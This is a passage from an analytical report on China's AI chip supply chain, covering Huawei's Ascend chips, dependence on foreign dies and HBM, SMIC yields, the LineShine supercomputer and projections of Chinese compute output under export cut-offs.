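TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they were made, completed its first analyses of the 910C in August 2025 (TechInsights, 2025). In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the firm had found dies from TSMC and an older type of HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and TSMC is the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips.

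Bloomberg said only that "at least some" of Huawei's chips used these parts. But in their April 2025 article on CloudMatrix, Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had examined 910C chips and their predecessor, the 910B, and found TSMC dies in every one. Huawei got around American sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through the company Sophgo.

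*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies this way. It also estimates shipments of 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so these chips needed about two million dies. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered all these chips, with around 900,000 left for manufacturing losses. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, so the actual mix of TSMC and SMIC dies is uncertain.

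Huawei stockpiled memory too. Chinese buyers obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, and Samsung shipped seven million of them in the month between when the United States announced controls in December 2024 and when it began enforcing them. Some HBM still reached China after that, because the rules restricted HBM sold on its own but allowed it inside chips below a certain performance. According to Patel and colleagues, one supplier attached the memory to a cheap processor, apparently with weak solder, so that Chinese buyers could melt it off and reuse it. They believe this route closed in 2025.

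A Huawei-designed chip like the 910C can still contain foreign parts, because design is only one stage of making it. After Huawei finishes the design, a factory makes the dies, a memory company supplies the HBM, and a packaging plant joins them. Designing the chip lets Huawei decide how it works and write software to suit it, but doesn't give Huawei a factory that can make more. Nvidia also relies on TSMC and Korean memory makers, but it can legally buy from them.

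Most of the evidence about Huawei's clusters therefore belongs to access level 2, at which Chinese firms lack imported AI chips but still have foreign components. The serving results from CloudMatrix show how well Chinese engineers use chips made with those components, but don't show that China could make the same chips without them, at level 3.

### Smaller dies and substitute memory in the Ascend 950

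Huawei designed the Ascend 950 for a time when its stockpiles of foreign parts would be running out. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Epoch AI estimates that the 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres each. It thinks Huawei made them smaller because it expected SMIC to produce far more of them.

Smaller dies help because defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies. A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model,

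share of working dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield of 70%, the share of dies that work. With the same density of defects, the yield would be about 18% for the 910C's dies and 35% for the 950's. Ignoring waste at the edges, a standard wafer has room for about 106 of the 910C's dies or 177 of the 950's smaller ones. That would give enough working dies for about nine 910Cs or 31 of the 950s. The 950 has only two thirds of the 910C's peak 8-bit performance, but a wafer of 950s would provide about twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

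These yields are only illustrative, and manufacturers can still use some damaged dies by switching off the faulty part. But the estimate for the 950 is close to the industry guess of 40% for SMIC.

SMIC's best process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which is several generations old, according to a study of a phone processor made with N+3 (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). China cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes, each of which adds cost and another chance of error. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its Rubin chips.

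Analysts disagree about whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that yields would be too low, because AI chips are much larger than phone processors. Yet TrendForce relays a Chinese report that SMIC uses N+3 to make the 950PR, the cheaper version of the 950. Both could be right, because a buyer with no alternative may accept low yields even though they make each chip expensive and use up factory capacity. Smaller dies also improve yields.

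Memory was harder to replace, so Huawei made two versions of the chip with the same computing dies. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of fast memory with a bandwidth of 4 TB/s. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes at only 1.6 TB/s, half the bandwidth of the 910C. Epoch AI believes the 950PR's memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows it too far from the dies to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese company CXMT already made LPDDR in large quantities.

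Huawei recommends the 950PR chip for prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt, where slower memory reduces performance less. Huawei can then reserve its scarce fast memory for chips used to generate answers.

TrendForce lists the 950PR at 112 gigabytes of memory and 1.4 TB/s of bandwidth, both exactly seven eighths of the announced figures. This may be because Huawei switches off one of eight memory modules, which would let it sell chips with a faulty module.

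Prices show how scarce fast memory has become. *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (CNews, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, says Chinese makers raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in two months. By September, a 950DT cost more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) and a 950PR more than 80,000. Both use the same computing dies, so most of the roughly 170,000-yuan difference probably reflects the memory and its scarcity. Chinese companies were still getting some foreign HBM through the grey market, at even higher prices.

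Huawei calls the memory in the 950 series its own, but it hasn't said who makes it. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet producing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. Epoch AI expects domestic HBM to support only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026.

Huawei is also working on a different way to build fast memory. An ordinary HBM stack connects its layers through tiny vertical holes filled with metal. Huawei's design joins whole wafers face to face, then connects a stack of five to a control chip, according to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026). The design has 4,096 data lines, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. Huawei plans to present it at a conference in 2027. The company also plans to equip the Ascend 960 with Huawei's own memory, which would have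 a bandwidth of 9.6 TB/s, more than Nvidia's B300 has.

The method demands extremely precise alignment, and one bad layer may make the whole stack useless. It also needs special machines, and Epoch AI names the Austrian company EV Group as the key supplier of those that join whole wafers. Export controls don't cover these machines, so memory from a Chinese factory could still depend on European equipment.

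### The rest of the parts list

The table lists the main suppliers of each part, with a rough judgement of the Chinese alternatives. Public evidence is much thinner for generators, chillers and power equipment than for chips, so those rows are less certain.

| Part | Main foreign suppliers | Leading Chinese suppliers | Does the Chinese part match in performance? | Can China make enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
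| Logic dies for AI chips | TSMC | SMIC | No, about half the transistor density | Not yet, because yields are low |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC | No, about two generations behind | No, this is the worst shortage |
| Server processors | Intel, AMD | Huawei, Hygon | Good enough for most AI servers | Uncertain, since TSMC may make some of them |
| Ordinary memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | CXMT | Nearly | Increasingly |
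| Flash storage | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron, Kioxia | YMTC | Broadly yes | Largely |
| Hard drives | Seagate, Western Digital, Toshiba | None of any size | No | No |
| Network switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell | Huawei, Centec | Huawei's are competitive, others are behind | Uncertain |
| Optical modules | Coherent | InnoLight, Eoptolink | Yes | Yes, with large exports |
| Lasers and signal processors for those modules | Lumentum, Coherent, Broadcom, Marvell | Yuanjie and others for lasers | Not for the fastest modules | Partly |
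| Backup generators | Cummins, Caterpillar, Rolls-Royce | Weichai, Yuchai | Nearly | Probably |
| Chillers | Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls, Daikin | Gree, Midea, Haier | Yes for most sites | Yes |
| Transformers and power electronics | Schneider Electric, Eaton, Vertiv, Infineon | Huawei, TBEA, Kehua | Yes, except for some power chips | Yes, with large exports |

The rows on server processors and switches are uncertain for the same reason as the 910C. TSMC made Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server processor before American sanctions. Some later Kunpeng cores perform about as well as AMD's Zen 3, a design from 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei preps new Kunpeng CPU with HBM*. That is fast enough for an AI server, where such processors mostly assign work to the AI chips.

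Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has unknowingly continued to make Huawei's server processors, ordered through shell companies, on a more advanced process than SMIC has. They suspect the same of the switch chips in CloudMatrix and think Huawei is stockpiling them. Nobody has published a teardown that settles the matter, as TechInsights did for the 910C.

Network switches get little attention, but a CloudMatrix system has 448 switch chips for its 384 AI chips. If TSMC does make these switch chips and stops, SMIC would have to make them with factory capacity it could otherwise use for Ascend dies. Most other Chinese operators build their networks from Broadcom or Nvidia parts, and replacing those would require new designs as well as new factories.

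China has made the most progress in ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues expected that in 2026 CXMT would have just under 15% of the world's production capacity for DRAM, the type of memory used in servers, phones and HBM. Ahmad and Wagner found CXMT memory in some of Huawei's newest phones and Samsung memory in others. CXMT's memory appears to be roughly one manufacturing generation older than Samsung's, a gap that would barely affect a server. Huawei's use of both suggests that it still values a foreign supplier for price, quality or quantity, even when a Chinese one exists.

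Samsung and SK Hynix make some of their memory in large factories in China. A Chinese server maker can buy this memory without importing it, but the supply still depends on the two Korean companies and the foreign tools they use.

Data centres use foreign hard drives to store huge training datasets and old checkpoints cheaply, while AI chips mostly read from faster flash storage. An operator that lost access to hard drives could use Chinese flash instead, which would cost more but would not stop a training run.

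China leads in assembling optical modules but not in making all of their parts. A module contains a laser, a light detector and usually a signal processor, which corrects transmission errors. The American companies Broadcom and Marvell supply most of the signal processors for the fastest modules.

Patel and colleagues report that Huawei avoided the signal processor in CloudMatrix by using modules with linear optics. The chips at each end of the link have to correct the signal instead. This is easier for Huawei than for most companies because it designs the chips, switches and cabling together. Linear optics also save power, so Huawei might have chosen them even without export controls.

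Generators and chillers are a smaller weakness. Operators have often preferred engines from Cummins, Caterpillar or Rolls-Royce's MTU brand because a backup generator must start within seconds after months idle, and these companies have long records of reliability. Some of them make engines in China through joint ventures. Chinese manufacturers also build large engines and could replace most imports, though operators would need time to test them. China makes more air-conditioning equipment than any other country, so operators who buy foreign chillers do so more for the brand than because China can't make them. The main gap in power equipment is some of the high-voltage chips that switch current on and off, for which companies such as Germany's Infineon are important suppliers.

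### What American data centres buy from China

Foreign buyers depend on Chinese suppliers for several of these parts. InnoLight and Eoptolink, both Chinese, are among the largest suppliers of fast optical modules to Nvidia and the American cloud companies. US developers also buy Chinese transformers because American factories have long waiting lists. Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion battery cells, which many data centres use for backup power.

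A missing transformer can delay an American site just as a missing chip can delay a Chinese one, but China's dependence would last longer. The United States can buy transformers from South Korea, Mexico or Europe, though it might pay more and wait longer. Some Chinese module makers also have factories in Thailand, and their modules often contain American signal processors, so a ban by either government would hurt companies in both countries. China, however, has no other legal source of advanced HBM, because all three major producers are subject to the American controls.

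China has more leverage in raw materials. It cut shipments of rare earths and magnets in response to American restrictions. According to Patel and colleagues, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get those shipments restarted. Chinese companies' access to foreign chips can therefore depend on bargaining over goods unrelated to computing.

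### From Tianhe-2 to LineShine

Supercomputers, which mainly run scientific simulations, provide the longest record of what Chinese engineers build when they lose access to American chips. The TOP500 list ranks these machines twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit arithmetic. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second.

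| | Tianhe-2 | Sunway TaihuLight | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First led the TOP500 | June 2013 | June 2016 | June 2026 |
| Processors | Intel | Chinese design | Chinese design |
| HPL speed | 0.034 exaflops | 0.093 exaflops | 2.198 exaflops |
| Share of theoretical peak | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| Power | 17.8 MW | 15.3 MW | 42.2 MW |
| Billion operations per second per watt | 1.9 | 6.1 | 52 |

Like the Nvidia clusters that Chinese AI companies later built, the Tianhe-2 supercomputer depended on American chips. Chinese engineers designed its network and assembled the system, but the main processors came from Intel. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply more chips for an upgrade, citing the use of Chinese supercomputers in nuclear weapons research.

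TaihuLight took first place a little over a year later with Chinese processors, and was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Chinese engineers had been developing that family of processors for about a decade, so it was not a sudden response to the refusal. Tianhe-2 better shows the effect of losing a supplier. Its owners had planned to reach about 0.1 exaflops with new Intel chips. The upgraded machine, with Chinese chips, didn't appear on the list until 2018, at 0.061 exaflops.

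TaihuLight also had a serious weakness in memory. The HPCG test measures performance on calculations that must constantly fetch data, so it resembles many scientific programs more closely than HPL does. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives TaihuLight's HPCG result as 0.3% of its peak. LineShine, which has HBM, reached 0.8% and also ranked first on the HPCG list.

China largely stopped submitting its fastest machines to the rankings around 2021, after the United States sanctioned several of its supercomputing organisations. Tom's Hardware reports that two other very fast machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known only through scientific papers. LineShine may therefore be a less sudden advance than it appears from the rankings.

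TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gave the speed of LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, as 2.198 exaflops. That is about 80% of its theoretical peak and 21% faster than the American machine El Capitan. LineShine kept first place in November, when the top ten were unchanged (TOP500, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), LineShine uses 42.2 MW and El Capitan uses 29.7 MW. LineShine therefore does about 15% less computation per watt.

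### What LineShine proves

LineShine is strong evidence of Chinese skill in processor design. Each of its 22,680 servers has two LX2 processors with 304 cores apiece. Most rival machines pair ordinary processors with GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic, but LineShine has no GPUs. Its designers instead put units for matrix multiplication inside the processor, which avoids the delay of sending data to a separate chip, as Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) explains.

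The HPL result also required good software. Dongarra reports that the test used about 37.6 million equations. At eight bytes per number, their matrix of coefficients would take up 11.3 petabytes, nearly eight times the capacity of LineShine's fast memory (HBM). The software had to keep moving data from ordinary memory into HBM without leaving the processors idle. LineShine still reached 80% of its peak performance, compared with 66% for El Capitan.

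LineShine's network, LingQi, is also a Chinese design. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation run on the machine, reports that the network hardware sits in the same package as the processor and can read both kinds of memory directly. Only one of the network's four layers uses optical links, so LineShine needs fewer optical modules. Dongarra gives the capacity between two halves of the machine as at least 3.5 petabits per second, whereas about 18 petabits per second would be needed for every server in one half to send to the other at full speed. The designers appear to have accepted a bottleneck for long-distance traffic to make the network cheaper, much as Huawei did with UB-Mesh.

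The operating system is Kylin, a Chinese version of Linux, and the machine can run PyTorch. Linux and PyTorch both originated abroad, but anyone can copy and modify them, so a foreign government would struggle to cut off China's access.

The National Supercomputing Center says LineShine's processors, network, storage and system software are all homegrown (Global Times, *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world*, 2026). Hard drives are a likely exception, because the slower part of LineShine's storage includes them and no Chinese company makes them on a large scale. The LX2 processor also uses a foreign instruction set, the list of commands that a processor understands. This one is Armv9, which the British company Arm designed (Maruccia, *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer*, 2026). Losing the right to use it could hamper future designs but wouldn't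 stop existing machines.

### Who made the chips?

Dongarra writes that nobody has stated the LX2's exact model, manufacturing process or manufacturer. Harold (2026), in *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500, and it did it without GPUs*, identifies Huawei as the supplier, although the official TOP500 entry doesn't. SMIC is the most obvious manufacturer, and it would have used imported tools. But Huawei has obtained TSMC dies before, and LineShine is small enough that stockpiled dies could have supplied it. Its 45,360 processors have two dies each, or about 91,000 in total, which is 3% of the number Huawei is thought to have received from TSMC for its Ascend chips.

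Liu (2026) reports in *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking* that Lu Yutong, LineShine's chief designer, said the HBM was domestic as well. The small size of the stacks gives this some support, because a new Chinese producer might well start with smaller stacks, which are easier to make. Each processor has 32 gigabytes in eight stacks, or four gigabytes per stack, while Epoch AI assumes that the foreign HBM in China's stockpile came in 16-gigabyte stacks.

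Even if all the HBM in LineShine is Chinese, it amounts to only about 1.45 petabytes. That would be enough for around 11,000 Ascend 910Cs, a tenth of the number at Huawei's Horinger site. LineShine may show that China can make HBM, but it is no evidence that China can make enough for AI data centres.

### Performance on AI work

LineShine does less well with the lower-precision arithmetic that AI models use. The HPL-MxP test solves the same kind of problem as HPL but does most of the calculations at lower precision and then corrects the result. LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflops, less than half of El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine was 3.6 times faster on HPL-MxP than on HPL, compared with 9.2 times for El Capitan.

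The cause is the processor's design, since LineShine's peak with 16-bit numbers is only four times its peak with 64-bit numbers. Its 7.92 exaflops is about 72% of the 16-bit peak, which suggests that the software again used most of the hardware's capacity.

In 16-bit arithmetic, LineShine has a peak of about 11 exaflops, equal to roughly 11,000 Nvidia H100s. Its 8-bit peak equals about 20,000 H100s, but only for whole numbers, which are useful for serving models and much less useful for training them. LineShine is the world's top-ranked supercomputer, but by the 16-bit measure it has about a seventh of the computing power of Horinger and less than 1% of that of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Neither site is on the TOP500. Andrew Rohl, who runs an Australian supercomputing centre, told Liu that many of the most powerful AI systems are never entered.

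Engineers have trained AI models on LineShine, though the published examples are scientific models. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model that predicts the forces between atoms. The model has 11.5 billion parameters, of which about 2.9 billion are active at a time. The training program ran at 1.2 exaflops, or 24% of LineShine's 32-bit peak, on more than 12 million cores. On a second machine, with about 45,000 GPU-type chips, it reached 35.5% of peak but a slightly lower total speed.

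This result shows that Chinese engineers can spread one training job over most of a very large machine with no Nvidia chips. The result is hard to compare with the 30% that Huawei reported for its Pangu language model, because predicting atomic forces requires 32-bit numbers and a more complicated training calculation, while language models use shorter numbers.

HPL is also a weak test of reliability over long runs. The number of equations and the measured speed imply that the run took about four and a half hours, while training a frontier language model takes weeks or months. A machine could fail every few hours and still complete the HPL test on a second attempt. Anyone planning to train such a model on LineShine would need to know how often it fails and how long it takes to recover. ByteDance published these figures for its Nvidia clusters.

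## How much capability would remain if foreign inputs were cut off?

Without foreign inputs, Chinese firms could still build AI data centres, but Huawei could supply new computing power at only about 2% of Nvidia's rate. Most of the foreign chips already in China would probably keep working for several years. In the long run, the greatest danger is losing imported chipmaking tools, because Chinese factories use them to make chips and memory.

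### Huawei's output without foreign memory

At access level 2, Chinese firms lose imported AI chips but keep foreign components. Epoch AI estimates that under these conditions Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

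Epoch AI built up its estimate from each source of memory, because memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. The table shows the computing power in each group, counting a 910C as 0.76 H100s and a 950 as 0.505.

| Memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory without HBM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 327,000 |
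| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The groups add up to 867,000 H100-equivalents, within 2% of Epoch AI's total. At level 3, Huawei would lose all the chips that use foreign HBM. These make up 34% of its chips but 42% of its computing power, because the 910C has more peak computing power than the 950. Huawei could still make 990,000 chips, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. That is 2.2% of Nvidia's output and about a third of the computing power at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

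Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI added 556,000 H100-equivalents at that site between early April and mid-June 2026. By that estimate, one American company installed more in ten weeks than Huawei could make in a year without foreign memory. China also has rivals besides Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

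Even 500,000 may be too high, because it includes the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, and Downing found in November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Without those chips, Huawei's output would fall to 379,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6% of Nvidia's. A ban on components could also cut off the switch chips that TSMC may be making for Huawei.

Huawei is moving towards level 3 even without a new ban, since Epoch AI expects its stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, smuggled memory will be the main difference between levels 2 and 3. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

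Sales figures give a rough check on the total of 1.5 million chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to data from the research firm IDC cited in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan). It would have to ship another 928,000 in the second half to reach the total, which is possible because the 950DT was not due until the fourth quarter. At the first-half pace, shipments for the year would be about a quarter below 1.5 million.

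Other Chinese chipmakers would add fairly little. According to IDC, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head has 7% of the Chinese market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Those shares come to about 380,000 chips in the first half of the year. ChinaTalk's estimates of past sales imply that the average chip from these four equals about 0.18 H100s. At that rate, they would supply about 135,000 H100-equivalents in a full year, though their newest chips may be more powerful.

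A forecast from the research firm DIGITIMES (2026) gives a similar result. The firm expects Chinese vendors to ship a total of 2.123 million high-end chips in 2026. If Huawei ships 1.5 million of them, the others would ship about 620,000, or roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents.

These companies would also have trouble getting memory at level 3. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei takes 75% of the HBM made by CXMT, China's main producer. The remaining 25% would supply about 70,000 chips like the 950DT, or 36,000 H100-equivalents. China's total output at level 3 would therefore be about 535,000 H100-equivalents if the other makers all depended on HBM, and up to 635,000 if they could replace it entirely. Even the higher figure is less than 3% of Nvidia's output.

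Engineering skill would suffer less than chip supply at levels 2 and 3. Moving from CUDA to CANN contributed to DeepSeek's failed training attempt in 2025, but Huawei and probably Meituan have since shown that large training runs on Ascend are possible. At level 3, three quarters of Huawei's new chips would be 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. Engineers would have to divide the work between the 950PRs and the scarce 950DTs, and keep the 950DTs busy.

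### What would happen to the foreign chips already in China?

Foreign chips provide about half of the AI computing power inside China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms have legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign companies and obtained another 452,000 through smuggling, compared with 904,000 in Chinese-designed chips. The smuggling estimate is the least certain, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. A full cut-off would also end access to computing rented abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million H100-equivalents.

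If each chip fails once every five years, as in large training runs, the loss of capacity depends on how many of those failures are permanent. Operators can fix many with a restart, a new cable or a part from another server. Failures in a chip's HBM are harder to repair, and memory faults are a common cause of interruptions in those runs. The table therefore shows how much of the 912,000 H100-equivalents would remain if one failure in five were permanent, and if all were.

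| Time after the cut-off | One failure in five is permanent | Every failure is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 876,000 | 747,000 |
| 3 years | 809,000 | 501,000 |
| 5 years | 747,000 | 336,000 |

The middle column is more realistic, at least for the first few years. Older chips may fail more often, and Chinese firms bought their last legal A800s and H800s in 2023. Owners could take working parts from broken servers, but this gets harder as fewer matching machines remain. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, so they are an early test of how well China can maintain chips without its help. ChinaTalk says it is still unclear how easily other engineers can repair them, and their owners have good reasons not to publish failure records.

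If Nvidia stopped providing software, the versions already installed would still work, and Chinese engineers could write their own improvements, as DeepSeek did for its H800s. They would have more trouble with faults inside Nvidia's code, such as the driver problem that Tencent needed Nvidia's help to confirm. After a few years, new models and new versions of common AI programs might also not work with the old drivers.

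Measuring the installed stock in H100-equivalents understates its usefulness for serving models. China's roughly 1.5 million H20s have fast memory, with the combined bandwidth of about 1.8 million H100s. The chips Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory would together have the bandwidth of only about 645,000 H100s. At that rate, Huawei would need nearly three years to replace the H20s' bandwidth.

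Today's services would therefore probably continue after a cut-off. ChinaTalk separately estimates from demand that China needs at least 431,000 H100-equivalents to serve models and 128,000 to train them. China has about 1.8 million inside the country, but growing demand could use up the surplus quickly. If the computing needed for serving grew fivefold in a year, the total need would reach almost 2.3 million. If it only doubled each year, the existing stock would last about two years. Shortages could begin sooner because much of the stock is weak or scattered chips.

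The chips would become outdated for training long before most of them wore out. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the computing used for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that pace, a run three years from now would need 74 times as much computing as one today. A cluster that can do today's run in a month would need more than six years for the later one, even if none of its chips failed.

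### Why level 4 threatens Chinese-made dies

SMIC makes Huawei's dies in China, but with foreign machines. To make a die, a factory deposits thin films on a wafer, prints patterns on them with light, etches away parts of the films, and repeats these steps many times. ASML supplies the most important printing machines, and American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply equipment for other steps. At level 3, SMIC can still buy some of these machines and get them serviced, but at level 4 it can do neither.

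SMIC is especially vulnerable because it prints the finest layers in several passes, and each pass has to line up almost perfectly with the one before. A worn part can stop a machine, or make it less accurate so that fewer dies work. If, for illustration, SMIC's machines ran for 80% of their former hours and its die yield fell from 40% to 30%, its output of working dies would fall to 60% of its former level (0.8 × 0.75). How quickly this happened would depend on SMIC's stock of spare parts and how much maintenance Chinese engineers could do themselves.

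CXMT's HBM also depends on foreign tools. Joining the layers of a memory stack involves etching deep holes, filling them with metal, and grinding the wafers thin. Epoch AI lists foreign suppliers for all of these steps, and current American controls cover only some of them. China can still freely import many bonding, cutting and inspection machines, so a complete ban would hurt memory production much more than present policy does.

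Such a ban would first stop factories from expanding. Epoch AI's forecasts rely on an estimate from SemiAnalysis that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. If CXMT couldn't expand beyond 30,000, Huawei's output in 2028 from Chinese HBM would be about half of what Epoch AI predicts. This figure allows for the roughly five months it takes to turn a wafer into a finished chip. It also assumes that none of the existing machines break down, an assumption that becomes less likely to hold each year.

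Chinese companies may be preparing for a cutoff. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond dies together, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Epoch AI warns that this is a noisy signal, and Chinese factories may just need more machines. Either way, equipment that arrives before a ban would make the first years of the ban easier.

Chinese toolmakers are also developing replacements for foreign tools. Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026 and has developed a new etching process for memory, according to Epoch AI and Global Times' *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. The same article says that the chip designer MetaX uses an entirely domestic manufacturing process for its C600. This would be much more significant if the factory's machines were also Chinese, but the article doesn't say whether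 they are. Lithography machines are the hardest to replace, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions of the most advanced ones until after 2030.

At level 4, Chinese data-centre engineers would keep their knowledge, but they would spend more time maintaining old clusters and less time learning to run larger ones. Engineers in chip factories, however, would probably learn faster, because they would have to repair and replace machines that foreign companies now service.

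### Projections for 2028 and 2030

If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to produce about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia would be producing nearly 100 million a year by then, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. The Huawei figure excludes chips like the 950PR, which don't use HBM.

The reasons for the gap change over time. In the table, multiplying the first row by the second gives roughly the third.

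| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

China's memory shortage eases a great deal, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that the total gap only halves. The gap in memory bandwidth also roughly halves, from 71-fold to 32-fold, so Huawei would do better at serving models than the 1% figure suggests.

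HBM yield may be the most important assumption. One bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of surviving the stacking process, 66% of eight-layer stacks will work. At 90%, 43% of eight-layer stacks and 28% of 12-layer stacks will work. Epoch AI assumes that the first 950DTs use eight-layer stacks, which suit CXMT's current abilities better.

The estimate for a single year can also depend heavily on when the expansion happens. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer numbers only at the end of that year, and adds the five-month delay. Together, these assumptions cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but they make less difference by 2028.

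Better designs, including the HBM that Huawei plans to present in 2027, could help. But a good design doesn't guarantee a high yield, and Huawei needs quantity most urgently.

Huawei has also accelerated its chip plans. According to Global Times, it expects the Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei now aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from fourfold in its earlier plans. Part of this improvement comes from specialising in shorter number formats, so it wouldn't help every program equally. Even if the higher target increased Huawei's 2028 output by 75%, that output would still be below 2% of Nvidia's.

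In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese factories produce 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei's output could then rise sharply, to 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, which is still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The estimate assumes specifications for a chip that Huawei hasn't described yet.

SMIC probably could not make enough dies for this scenario, which assumes that memory remains the limit. If Huawei's only gain over the 950 in computing per square millimetre of silicon were the 20% increase in density that Epoch AI expects from SMIC's next process, it would need roughly 20 to 30 times as much working silicon as in all its 950s of 2026. Better chip designs would reduce this number, but SMIC would still have to expand its factories enormously, improve its yield, or both.

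SMIC's estimated die yields leave a lot of room for improvement. TrendForce puts the yield of its N+3 and N+4 processes at around 20%, compared with an industry guess of 40%. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. Raising yield from 20% to 60% would triple the number of working dies without any new machines.

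Factory capacity is already tight. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes factory capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Factory capacity may become the main limit at levels 2 and 3 once CXMT can make enough HBM.

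Huawei's long-term answer is to stack one layer of logic on top of another, a method it calls LogicFolding. Two layers can hold nearly twice as many transistors in the same area without better lithography. Huawei's 2026 phone chip uses the method for only its most critical parts, which reportedly gives it 54% more transistors per square millimetre.

Large AI chips are much harder to stack than small phone chips because both layers have to work and larger dies are more likely to have defects. If a small phone die has a yield of 70%, about half of two-layer stacks will work. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die has a yield of 12%, and only about 1% of its stacks will work. Huawei doesn't plan to use the method in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack much denser dies in 2028.

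### Can cheap power make up for weak chips?

Cheap power allows an owner to run more weak chips, but the owner has to have the chips first. The number of chips sets the limit whenever

chips available × power per chip < IT power available

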